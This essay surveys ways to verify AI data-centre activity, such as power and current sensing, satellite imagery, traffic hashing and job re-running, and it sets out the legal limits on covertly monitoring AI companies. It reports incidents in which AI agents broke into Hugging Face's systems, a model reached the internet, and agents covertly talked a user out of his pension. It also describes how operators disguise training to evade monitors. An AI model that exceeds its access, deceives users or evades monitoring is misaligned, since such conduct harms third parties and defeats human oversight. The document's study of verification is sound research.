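Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large AI data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how noticeable this equipment is at sites of different sizes. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA accelerator, draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out.

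A site with 1,000 accelerators usually has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred accelerators fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test in which a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and they acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

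Infrared images show how warm the roofs and cooling equipment are, which can indicate whether a finished building is in use. But accelerators give off heat whatever they are computing. Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but they too capture only the outside of the building and need access to the airspace.

Analysts can learn more about a facility by combining satellite images with documents. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used both, including building permits and company documents, to catalogue the largest AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalogue covers sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could attribute far more chips, 15.7 million, to their owners, so it is often easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is.

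Hidden sites are a serious problem for a treaty between rival states. They matter less for checking a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which tends to announce its largest data centres to investors and needs permits to build them. In most of this year's incidents, outsiders could already name the computers' owner and needed to know what was happening on the machines, not where to find them.

### The electricity supply

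A data centre uses a lot of electricity around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night than by day. A utility could search its records for customers with steady, high consumption, but it would also find some that are not AI companies, such as cryptocurrency mines and factories that run continuously. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A data centre that draws only 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers. Utility records also omit any power a site generates itself.

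The total power draw of a known site gives a rough idea of its size. A site with 100,000 accelerators that each draw 700 watts would need 70 megawatts for the accelerators alone. On Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of 10 megawatts for every 10,000 accelerators, the whole site would draw about 100 megawatts, which leaves 30 for cooling and other equipment. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts, more than nine times as much.

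A single trial can use a very small share of a facility's power. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach involved about 1,200 agents, and OpenAI has not said how much power they used. Even if each agent kept a whole accelerator busy all the time, at 1 kilowatt per accelerator including overhead, the test would draw 1.2 megawatts, or 0.13% of the capacity of a site like Colossus 2.

The true figure was probably lower, because an accelerator can serve several agents at once and agents spend much of their time waiting for other programs. If 40 agents shared a server with eight accelerators, the test would need 30 servers (240 accelerators) and draw 0.24 megawatts, about 0.025% of the site's capacity.

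A 1% change in the site's total draw, caused by warm weather or a busy hour for its chatbot, would be about 9.5 megawatts. That is eight times the generous estimate of the test's draw and 39 times the lower one. Moving the test to a separate building would hardly help an outside observer, because a 1.2-megawatt site looks much like any other commercial building from above.

### How much computation, and is it training?

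An accelerator's power draw does not convert neatly into an amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the energy a chip uses over a given period with a simple equation:

E = r × C + E₀

Here C is the number of calculations, r is the average energy per calculation, and E₀ is the energy the chip uses for everything else, including idling. An outside meter measures only E. On NVIDIA's A100 accelerator, the researchers found that r ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how precisely the chip represented the numbers. One joule could therefore power between 51 billion and 1.3 trillion calculations.

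The range is narrower if the operator declares what the chip was doing and the verifier can confirm it. But some of the energy will still have more than one possible explanation. In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done at full speed in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because the chip calculates faster in some formats than in others.)

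The 116% figure is a cautious upper limit, and the researchers showed that the true worst case is at least 41%. Even at 41%, power measurements alone are weak evidence if the operator wants to deceive the verifier. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9% in the most favourable case.

A meter that takes readings several times a second can reveal more about the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, which takes less power than calculating. The site's power use therefore rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

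*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated five-minute recordings from a meter on a site's main supply, the program detected at least 96% of large training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of the recordings without such a run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a normal electricity meter that records consumption every quarter of an hour would not work.

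A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would give an honest operator about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the recordings from a whole day. This mattered most when the simulated operator tried to avoid detection. In the hardest cases, the program missed up to 73% of single recordings, but over a full day it caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In small training experiments, avoiding detection in these cases also required 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model.

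These results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre. The researchers took their model of training from earlier work on electricity grids, but had to devise their own model of inference, which they could not check against measurements. Other regular jobs could also produce a rhythm like training's and set off the alarm.

If the method works on real sites, its best use may be to check that a company has paused training. OpenAI said it had stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days in September, but outsiders had no way to check. Fast meters at all the sites it used might have shown whether large training runs had stopped. But OpenAI had not promised to stop all large runs, and the meters could not have shown which model a remaining run was training.

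### Traffic at the site boundary

A data centre that serves a popular chatbot constantly exchanges data with users, so the volume of traffic can hint at what the site does. The content is normally encrypted, so a telecoms company that carries the traffic can see its volume, timing and destination addresses but cannot read it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would keep evidence of this traffic without revealing its contents to an auditor. The device would sit on every connection between the accelerators and the outside world, usually just inside the point where the outer encryption ends. For each piece of data, it would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data.

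If the auditor later asked about a particular hash, the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without letting the auditor read it. An operator who changed or invented the data would produce the wrong hash. The auditor would not need to check every record. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

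Such a device might have been useful after the Hugging Face breach. The attack had to leave OpenAI's systems over a network, so the investigators could have confirmed that the company had given them all the outgoing traffic. But they could not have confirmed the same for the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged with one another, if these never left the site. The device also would not have warned anyone during the attack, because hashes do not show what the data means.

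The device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues think building a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The operator would have to agree to install it, and someone would have to watch the site to make sure no connection bypassed it.

### Cameras, network taps and sensors inside the building

Verifiers can get much better evidence if the operator lets them in. The simplest method is for inspectors to count the accelerators and install tamper-proof cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately wherever inspectors have access. The count shows the most computation the site could do, but the cameras don't show what the chips are calculating.

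A network tap inside the building copies the data that accelerators send one another, so that a secure computer can compare it with the work the operator declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that engineers could add some kinds of tap to existing chips. But nobody has yet shown how to prove from this data that the chips ran only the declared work.

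Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler approach of limiting the connections. For example, 128 accelerators could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to users but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a much larger training run.

Accelerators also report their own power use, temperature and activity to the software that manages them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these reports to identify training on nine types of accelerator with about 98% accuracy. When the operator tried to disguise the training, detection fell to 43% in the hardest case. The reports also pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier cannot be sure they are genuine.

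A verifier can avoid this problem by clamping its own sensor around an accelerator's power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on one NVIDIA H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). A side channel is a physical trace of computation, in this case the changing magnetic field around the cables. They took 10 million readings a second and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models left out of its training data.

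They then made another 680 recordings in which the operator tried to disguise training in four ways. They tested whether a classifier that had learned from three of the disguises could detect training hidden by the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training under the easier disguises, but only between 48% and 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule designed for the hardest disguise raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so an operator who used them would need more time and electricity.

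Companies have good reason to be wary of such sensors, because one sensitive enough to reveal a trial's purpose could also reveal trade secrets and private conversations. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier experiments in which researchers used side channels to recover an AI model's design and even the text users had typed. An AI company would probably insist on a sensor that records less, or on keeping the recordings in the building.

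### The November study of declared work

The studies above taught a program to recognise training from examples. In November, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what an accelerator will do, and the verifier records the current it draws while doing that work. A program then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from the recording, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work. This is a form of workload verification, since it checks whether the computation matches the declaration.

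Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second. He recorded 23.4 hours of work in 62 runs, using a language model with 168 million parameters. The largest commercial models are thousands of times bigger. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. He also recorded ordinary training, five kinds of disguised training and some non-AI work, all of which the program should have flagged.

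The program examined the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of those that contained training, disguised or not. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the hardware was generating text and 0.1% of those in which it was idle.

In another test, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference. The program monitored the accelerator continuously and raised an alarm only after flagging three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

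That false-alarm rate was measured over 8.8 hours, but the accelerator was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. No false alarm occurred while it was generating text, but that period was so short that the true rate during text generation could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per accelerator every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 accelerators, so a verifier would need to monitor only a sample of the chips or find a way to combine their readings.

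The results also depend on an honest and complete reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the program raised false alarms for 99.97% of the time the accelerator was idle. This would be a nuisance, but the verifier would notice it. In another version with an incomplete recording, the program missed all 188 hidden episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator who interfered with the recording could cause the same kind of silent failure.

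Verifiers can guard against this by supervising the recording and repeating it on several days. They can also run some training themselves to check that the program flags it. The version that silently failed flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single test would have exposed it. But Kimpson found that such a test does not reveal every fault, because a program can still detect ordinary training after losing the ability to detect some disguised kinds.

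The advantage of using declarations is clearer when a classifier is applied to unfamiliar work. Kimpson ran his own recordings through two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One wrongly identified all the prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed the hardest case of hidden training. A verifier could not have predicted from either classifier which mistake it would make.

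An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the accelerator did something undeclared, and harmless non-AI work also triggered alarms. More importantly for trials, the system may miss an undeclared purpose that uses a declared kind of computation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agents in the pension trial were all doing inference, that is, reading prompts and generating text. If a company had declared inference, neither use would be expected to trigger an alarm.

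Neither study tested reinforcement learning, in which the accelerators switch between running the model on tasks (inference) and training it. The sensors might well detect the training. But in September an OpenAI model reached the internet while attempting a task, when its accelerators were presumably doing inference.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

A verifier can find out what a computation was for by repeating part of it. The operator records the model, code, inputs and outputs for each job. The verifier chooses some jobs at random, reruns them on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results. The results may differ slightly even if the operator was honest, because accelerators do not always produce exactly the same output from the same input, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept.

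Re-running sampled jobs shows that their records are accurate, but not that the operator declared every job. Baker and colleagues suggest combining re-running with power meters or similar sensors. The verifier adds up the computation in all the declared jobs and checks whether the total is consistent with the sensor readings. If the total is substantially too low, the operator would need to explain the difference.

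A verifier could easily miss a small trial even if the operator declared it. Suppose the 1,200-agent test accounted for 0.025% of a site's records, the same as its share of the power in the lower estimate above. A verifier who selected 3,200 records at random would have about a 55% chance of picking at least one from the test.

The re-run might then confirm the company's declaration without revealing the danger. OpenAI could truthfully have declared its July test as an evaluation of hacking skill, and a matching result would have confirmed this even though the agents were attacking Hugging Face. To recognise the danger, the verifier would have had to read the agents' messages and know which systems they had permission to enter.

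The pension trial would be easier to recognise, because the agents had instructions to argue for one side. But many proposals for re-running would prevent the verifier from reading such inputs, to protect the company's secrets and its users' privacy. Instead, a program in the secure facility would check the inputs against specific rules. It could find the pension trial only if someone had included a rule against covert persuasion and the program could recognise such persuasion.

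### How feasible are these methods?

Three of these reports assess the methods for use in treaties between states. Baker and colleagues were mainly at RAND, an American research organisation. Scher and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has since proposed an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Koopmanschap and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity. The table compares their judgements and adds what an outsider would need to use each method on one company.

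| Method | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Koopmanschap and Barten | Needed to check one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A less robust supplement | Tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret sites | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | Money for the images |
| Utility records | Not one of the six main methods | Less reliable than tracking chips | Useful for large sites, much weaker for small ones | The utility's or a government's help |
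| Cameras and inspectors | Not one of the six main methods | Possible now, given access | Part of a sufficient system | The company's consent or a legal power |
| Network taps | Possible on existing chips, but with unsolved problems | Limits on outside connections are especially promising | Part of a sufficient system | The company's consent or a legal power |
| Power or current sensors | Possible on existing chips, but with unsolved problems | Identifying work this way is "likely difficult" | Part of a sufficient system | The company's consent or a legal power |
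| Re-running declared work | Probably needs separate, trusted computers | Needs a data centre both sides trust, "a tall order" | Part of a sufficient system | The company's consent and its records |

The reports disagree most about sites that verifiers already know. Koopmanschap and Barten think a combination of inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-running would be enough to prevent violations there, partly because verifiers could have the site shut down if all else failed. A treaty might give verifiers that power, but an outsider who wants to check a company's experiment usually lacks it. It would also be drastic to shut down a data centre because nobody can tell what one of its thousands of jobs is doing.

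Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, saying that most of the methods they discuss need years of research. Experiments in 2026 give some reason to revise their 2024 view of power measurements, but Scher and Thiergart were considering a state with enormous resources that could run any program it liked to mislead the sensors. Kimpson tested five fixed disguises on one accelerator and did not let the operator adapt to the program, so his results are better evidence about a moderately uncooperative company than about a determined state.

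All three reports also include checks that depend on people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, while Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because other reliable ways of checking their use are probably not ready.

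The proposals also deal with much larger activities than many of the trials that went wrong this year. Baker and colleagues limit their report to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller projects. That limit makes sense if the main danger is a new and much more powerful model, but a week-long test on a few hundred chips falls far below it.

### Using these methods on one company

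Some difficulties with treaties do not arise when the operator is a company. Rival states have to find a computer that neither could have tampered with, whereas a company and its government may be able to agree on an independent laboratory. A company is also less able than a state to keep a large data centre secret, because it needs permits, suppliers and a grid connection. A government with the legal power to install instruments can do so without the company's goodwill.

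A private evaluator like METR has to ask a company for access. Under the 2026 agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access to transcripts and monitoring records, which reveal far more about the purpose of a trial than an electrical current sensor could. The instruments would mainly help an evaluator check that the company had not left anything out. For example, the evaluator could compare the company's list of training runs with readings from a fast power meter and ask about any run missing from the list.

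A company that rents its computers needs the cloud provider's agreement before it can allow anything to be installed on them. But the provider's usage records already contain much of the information that outside instruments are meant to collect, so a government that wanted to know the scale of the pension trial could ask for those records instead of measuring the building. Neither the records nor the measurements would show that the agents had talked a man out of his pension.

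A journalist or a local resident can buy satellite images and read planning documents without help. They could see that a company had built a new data centre, estimate its power use from the cooling equipment and notice when it expanded. To learn about a particular trial, they would need a document, a recording or an account from inside the company, and the law restricts how they may get these.

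## Photographing, recording and intercepting without consent: the legal limits

An outsider without an invitation or legal authority may look at an AI company's buildings from the street, the air or orbit, and may usually publish what she sees. She may not hide a microphone in its offices, tap its cables or log in to its computers. Other acts are lawful only in some circumstances. For example, whether she may photograph a building site can depend on who wants the pictures, and whether she may record a meeting depends on the state where it takes place.

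### Two chemical plants photographed from the air

In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected two power plants at Dow Chemical's 2,000-acre site in Midland, Michigan, with the company's consent. When it asked to come back and take photographs, Dow refused. The agency could have applied for a warrant but instead hired a commercial photographer, who took about 75 pictures from a plane at heights between 1,200 and 12,000 feet. Under magnification, some showed power lines half an inch thick.

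In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the EPA did not need a warrant to photograph Dow's site from a plane, because this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. The plane was in public airspace, mapmakers commonly used the same kind of camera, and the pictures showed little more than the outlines of buildings and equipment. The other four justices pointed out how much Dow had done to keep its site private. It spent at least $3.25 million a year on security, and a roof over just one of its open-air plants would have cost about $15 million.

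Nine years before EPA's inspection, two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took 16 aerial pictures of a DuPont plant under construction in Beaumont, Texas. They refused to say who had hired them. DuPont claimed that a skilled person could use the pictures to work out its secret process for making methanol, much of which the finished plant would have hidden.

In *E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court let DuPont's trade-secret claim go ahead under Texas law. The Christophers argued that they had not trespassed, broken any aviation rule or betrayed a confidence, but the court said this did not matter. A company may copy a rival's process by studying the finished product or doing its own research, but it may not take the process from a rival that is making reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The court thought it unreasonable to make DuPont put a roof over a building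 site to prevent "a school boy's trick".

The results differ because the Fourth Amendment limits what the government may do, while trade-secret law limits people who want to exploit a secret. Dow had argued that its competitors could not lawfully have taken the pictures that EPA took. The Supreme Court replied that EPA wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it, and that trade-secret law would not stop an airline passenger or a mapmaker from photographing the plant unless they intended to use the secrets in the pictures.

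An unfinished data centre may likewise reveal a cooling or electrical layout that its roof will later hide. A researcher who uses a photograph to estimate the site's size is much safer legally than a consultant who sells the layout to a competing developer. But a court today might protect an AI company less readily than the court protected DuPont in 1970, because that decision concerned spying that a company could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented, and every large developer now knows that satellites photograph its building sites.

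### Thermal cameras and the privacy of a building

In January 1992, federal agents who suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under hot lamps in his Oregon home pointed a thermal camera at the house from a car. They saw that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search and presumptively required a warrant. The government argued that the camera had measured only heat leaving the house. The Court rejected this argument because a powerful directional microphone also picks up only sound leaving a house.

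The rule in *Kyllo* covers technology that reveals details of a home's interior that officials could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least if the public does not generally use that technology. The Court distinguished *Dow Chemical* partly because an industrial site does not have the special protection of a home. But *Dow Chemical* also recognised that a company can reasonably expect privacy inside its covered buildings, so it is unclear whether officials need a warrant to scan a data centre. They would have a good case for scanning without one if the image showed only that the building was in use.

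The spread of cameras and satellites also weakens a company's claim to privacy. In 1986 the government conceded that it might need a warrant for satellite surveillance, because the equipment was not generally available to the public. Anyone can now buy satellite images and cheap thermal cameras. The Fourth Amendment does not limit a private researcher unless she is working for the government.

### Intercepting and recording conversations

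The federal Wiretap Act applies to private people as well as officials. Its main section, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a phone call, an electronic message or a private spoken conversation, to attempt to do so, or to get someone else to do it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act specifically mentions listening devices on business premises.

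The Act's definition of an electronic communication covers nearly any transfer of data, so the Act would probably have protected the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before they attacked Hugging Face, even though Congress did not have AI agents in mind. An instrument that measures only a building's power draw does not intercept communications under the Act, because it does not capture their contents. If it were sensitive enough to recover what users had typed, its operator might be breaking the law.

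Federal law allows a participant to record a conversation without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California law is stricter: *Section 632* of the California Penal Code (2024) requires everyone's consent before anyone uses an electronic device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential conversation. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably suggest that at least one participant wants to keep it among the participants, but not if the participants should expect someone to overhear or record it.

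A first offence can bring a fine of $2,500 per violation and a jail or prison sentence. The people recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever is greater, according to David P. Shapiro Law, a criminal defence firm. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)* explains that a 1992 California law requires everyone's consent to record a mobile or cordless call, even if the call isn't confidential. Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications* reports a 2021 ruling that this law applies to people on the call as well as eavesdroppers.

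European countries also differ. In Britain, a participant may generally record a conversation for her own use, but intercepting a call without lawful authority is a crime. Germany makes it a crime to record private speech without consent, but allows people to publish such a recording if an overriding public interest requires it.

### Computer access and trade secrets

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to enter a computer, or part of one, that they have no permission to use. An activist who guessed a password to read OpenAI's logs would be committing a crime even if the logs showed that OpenAI's own agents had broken into someone else's systems. An employee with access to the logs is in a different position, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break this law merely by opening files they are allowed to open for an improper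 reason. California's computer-crime law is broader, and courts have applied it to people who had valid passwords but took data without permission.

Except where its whistleblower immunity applies, the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers people who obtain a company's secrets by improper means, such as theft, bribery, deception or electronic espionage, as well as people who reveal them. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

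Under a 2016 EU directive, a company's trade-secret claim should fail if the defendant acquired or revealed the secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest. This defence would not excuse a burglary or an illegal wiretap, but American journalists have no equally clear defence in statute.

### The journalist who receives a recording

In 1993, during a pay dispute between teachers and a school board in Pennsylvania, an unknown person recorded a mobile phone call between two union leaders. One of them said they might have to go to board members' homes and "blow off their front porches". The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Fred Vopper, a radio commentator, who broadcast it. The union leaders sued both men.

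In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, the Supreme Court ruled for Vopper by six votes to three. It assumed that the interception was illegal and that Vopper had reason to know this, so he had broken the Wiretap Act by disclosing what was on the tape. But the First Amendment, which guarantees freedom of speech, protected him because he had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and it concerned a matter of public importance.

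A journalist who received an illegal recording of AI researchers discussing an escaped agent would have a similar defence. She would probably lose it if she had asked someone to make the recording, because she would have taken part in the interception. Her defence would also be weaker if she published a model's design, because the Court did not decide whether the same protection covers trade secrets.

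Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, supported an even narrower rule. Breyer stressed that the tape contained a threat of physical harm, and that the speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping such a threat private. The majority needed both votes, so a journalist can rely on the decision more safely if the recording reveals a danger to the public. A recording that only showed managers arguing about a launch date might not be enough.

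The three dissenting justices thought the decision would encourage eavesdropping. They argued that interceptors are hard to catch, so the law should also stop other people from spreading what was intercepted. The majority replied that there was no evidence that punishing publishers reduced interceptions. Neither side had good data, but the majority's rule at least punishes the interceptor rather than the publisher.

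### Five people who want to know about a trial

A researcher who buys satellite images faces little legal risk, because she is not trespassing or recording a conversation and the images show only the outside of the facility. She should still find out who is paying for her work. If a rival developer has hired her to copy the layout of an unfinished building, she could be in the same position as the Christophers.

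Journalists who fly drones must obey aviation law as well as privacy law. They generally need a remote pilot certificate, because journalism doesn't count as recreational flying, and they must stay out of restricted airspace. FOX 35 Orlando's *Chinese tourist charged after allegedly flying drone in restricted airspace* describes the federal charges against a tourist accused of filming NASA's Kennedy Space Center by drone for about 12 minutes without a certificate. He told investigators he hadn't known the rules, and he could face up to a year in jail if convicted.

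In California, the journalist may also be liable if he flies a drone over private land without permission to film people's private, personal or family activities in an offensive way. The California Legislature (2015) added this rule on airspace to an existing privacy law. Footage of cooling towers doesn't show private activities, but the drone might also film an employee through a window as she cries on the phone to her husband. According to McManis Law, a California firm, an attempt can be enough, so the journalist could be liable even if he stayed outside the property and the film didn't come out.

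The researcher in the pension trial might want to record her manager refusing to stop it. If they meet behind a closed door in California, recording him secretly would probably be a crime. The state makes an exception for evidence of certain crimes, such as extortion and violent felonies, but covert advice about pensions is not one of them. In New York she could lawfully make the recording, though the company might dismiss her for it. In either state she could write down what he said as soon as she left the room, and a dated note would be useful evidence if he later denied the conversation.

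An evaluator who hears an engineer say that the monitoring system was off for a weekend may write this down. California's recording law applies only when someone uses an electronic device, so it doesn't prohibit handwritten notes. Using software to record and transcribe the meeting could break the law unless everyone has agreed to it. The evaluator's contract may still limit what she can publish.

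An activist who plants a microphone in the company's meeting room breaks federal law because none of the speakers has consented. She also breaks California law, and probably trespasses when she installs it. She would commit the federal crime even if the battery failed before anyone spoke. If the microphone worked, passing on what she heard would be a further crime. She would still be liable if she paid a cleaner to plant it, since she would then have procured the interception.

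### When a trial endangers the public

Some people would accept all this as a description of the law and still think the activist was right. They would say that a person may break down a door to reach someone in a burning house, and that a company running a dangerous trial has no better claim to be left alone. The argument has five premises:

- The trial seriously endangers people who have not agreed to the risk.
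- The company has the evidence and will not reveal it.
- No lawful channel will bring out the evidence in time.
- Secret listening probably would, and someone could then stop the trial.
- The listening would do less harm than it prevented.

The Hugging Face breach makes the danger credible, but a microphone might have revealed little about it. Two weeks before the attack, an activist listening in at OpenAI could have heard the on-call staff advise that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

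She might also mistake a harmless trial for a dangerous one. Safety researchers routinely discuss models that lie or try to escape, often in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. Suppose she listens in on 100 trials, of which two are really dangerous. If she recognises a dangerous trial 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time, she would raise an average of 1.8 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about 84% of her alarms would be false.

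Covert listening would do less damage if an alarm led only to an investigation and the listener gave her recording to a regulator instead of publishing it. But the Wiretap Act generally bars illegally intercepted calls and conversations as evidence in court and before government agencies. The recording could therefore complicate the case against the company and also help prove that the listener broke the law.

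The microphone also records people who have done nothing wrong. One engineer may be discussing her health, and another may be telling a colleague that he wants the trial to stop. In *Bartnicki*, the Court quoted a presidential commission's 1967 warning that people who fear a stranger is listening become less willing to voice criticism. This is a serious problem at an AI company, where an employee's objection may be the only check on a trial before it does harm. Korbak said that his former colleagues at OpenAI were already afraid to raise concerns, and a hidden microphone would give them another reason to keep quiet.

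The activist could try to intercept only the agents' messages, which contain no employee's words. In the pension trial, however, half of each conversation came from a user writing about his money. He has already been deceived, and he might not want a stranger to read his messages, even to help him.

A rival company or a foreign intelligence service could abuse such an exception by sending an engineer to plant the same microphone and claim to be worried about safety. The Christophers would not name their client, and nobody who later found an activist's device could be sure who it was planted for. Even an honest activist might keep recordings that reveal a model's design or security on a laptop that a competent spy could break into. If the trial is as dangerous as the activist believes, this information could help someone build a similar system with fewer precautions.

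The strongest reply to these objections is that lawful channels often fail, as they might in the pension trial. OpenAI was first warned in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If a recording could have forced the company to stop in that time, it would be hard to say that the staff's privacy mattered more than the security of Hugging Face's systems.

But to record a trial, an activist has to know which company, which room and which week. She could hardly have known this about OpenAI in May without a source inside the company. That source could have described the trial to a regulator or a lawyer without recording anything, and could have explained technical details that a recording leaves out. If a tip is too vague to persuade a regulator to act, it is also a poor reason to record everyone in a building.

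The argument therefore fails in almost every realistic case. It works best when someone has specific evidence of a grave and imminent danger, the authorities have refused to act, and a short recording of one conversation would probably change their minds. Someone who made that recording might be morally justified, but she should still expect prosecution. US courts normally accept a defence of necessity only if the harm was imminent and there was no reasonable legal alternative, and she would have to prove both about a trial she had seen only from outside.
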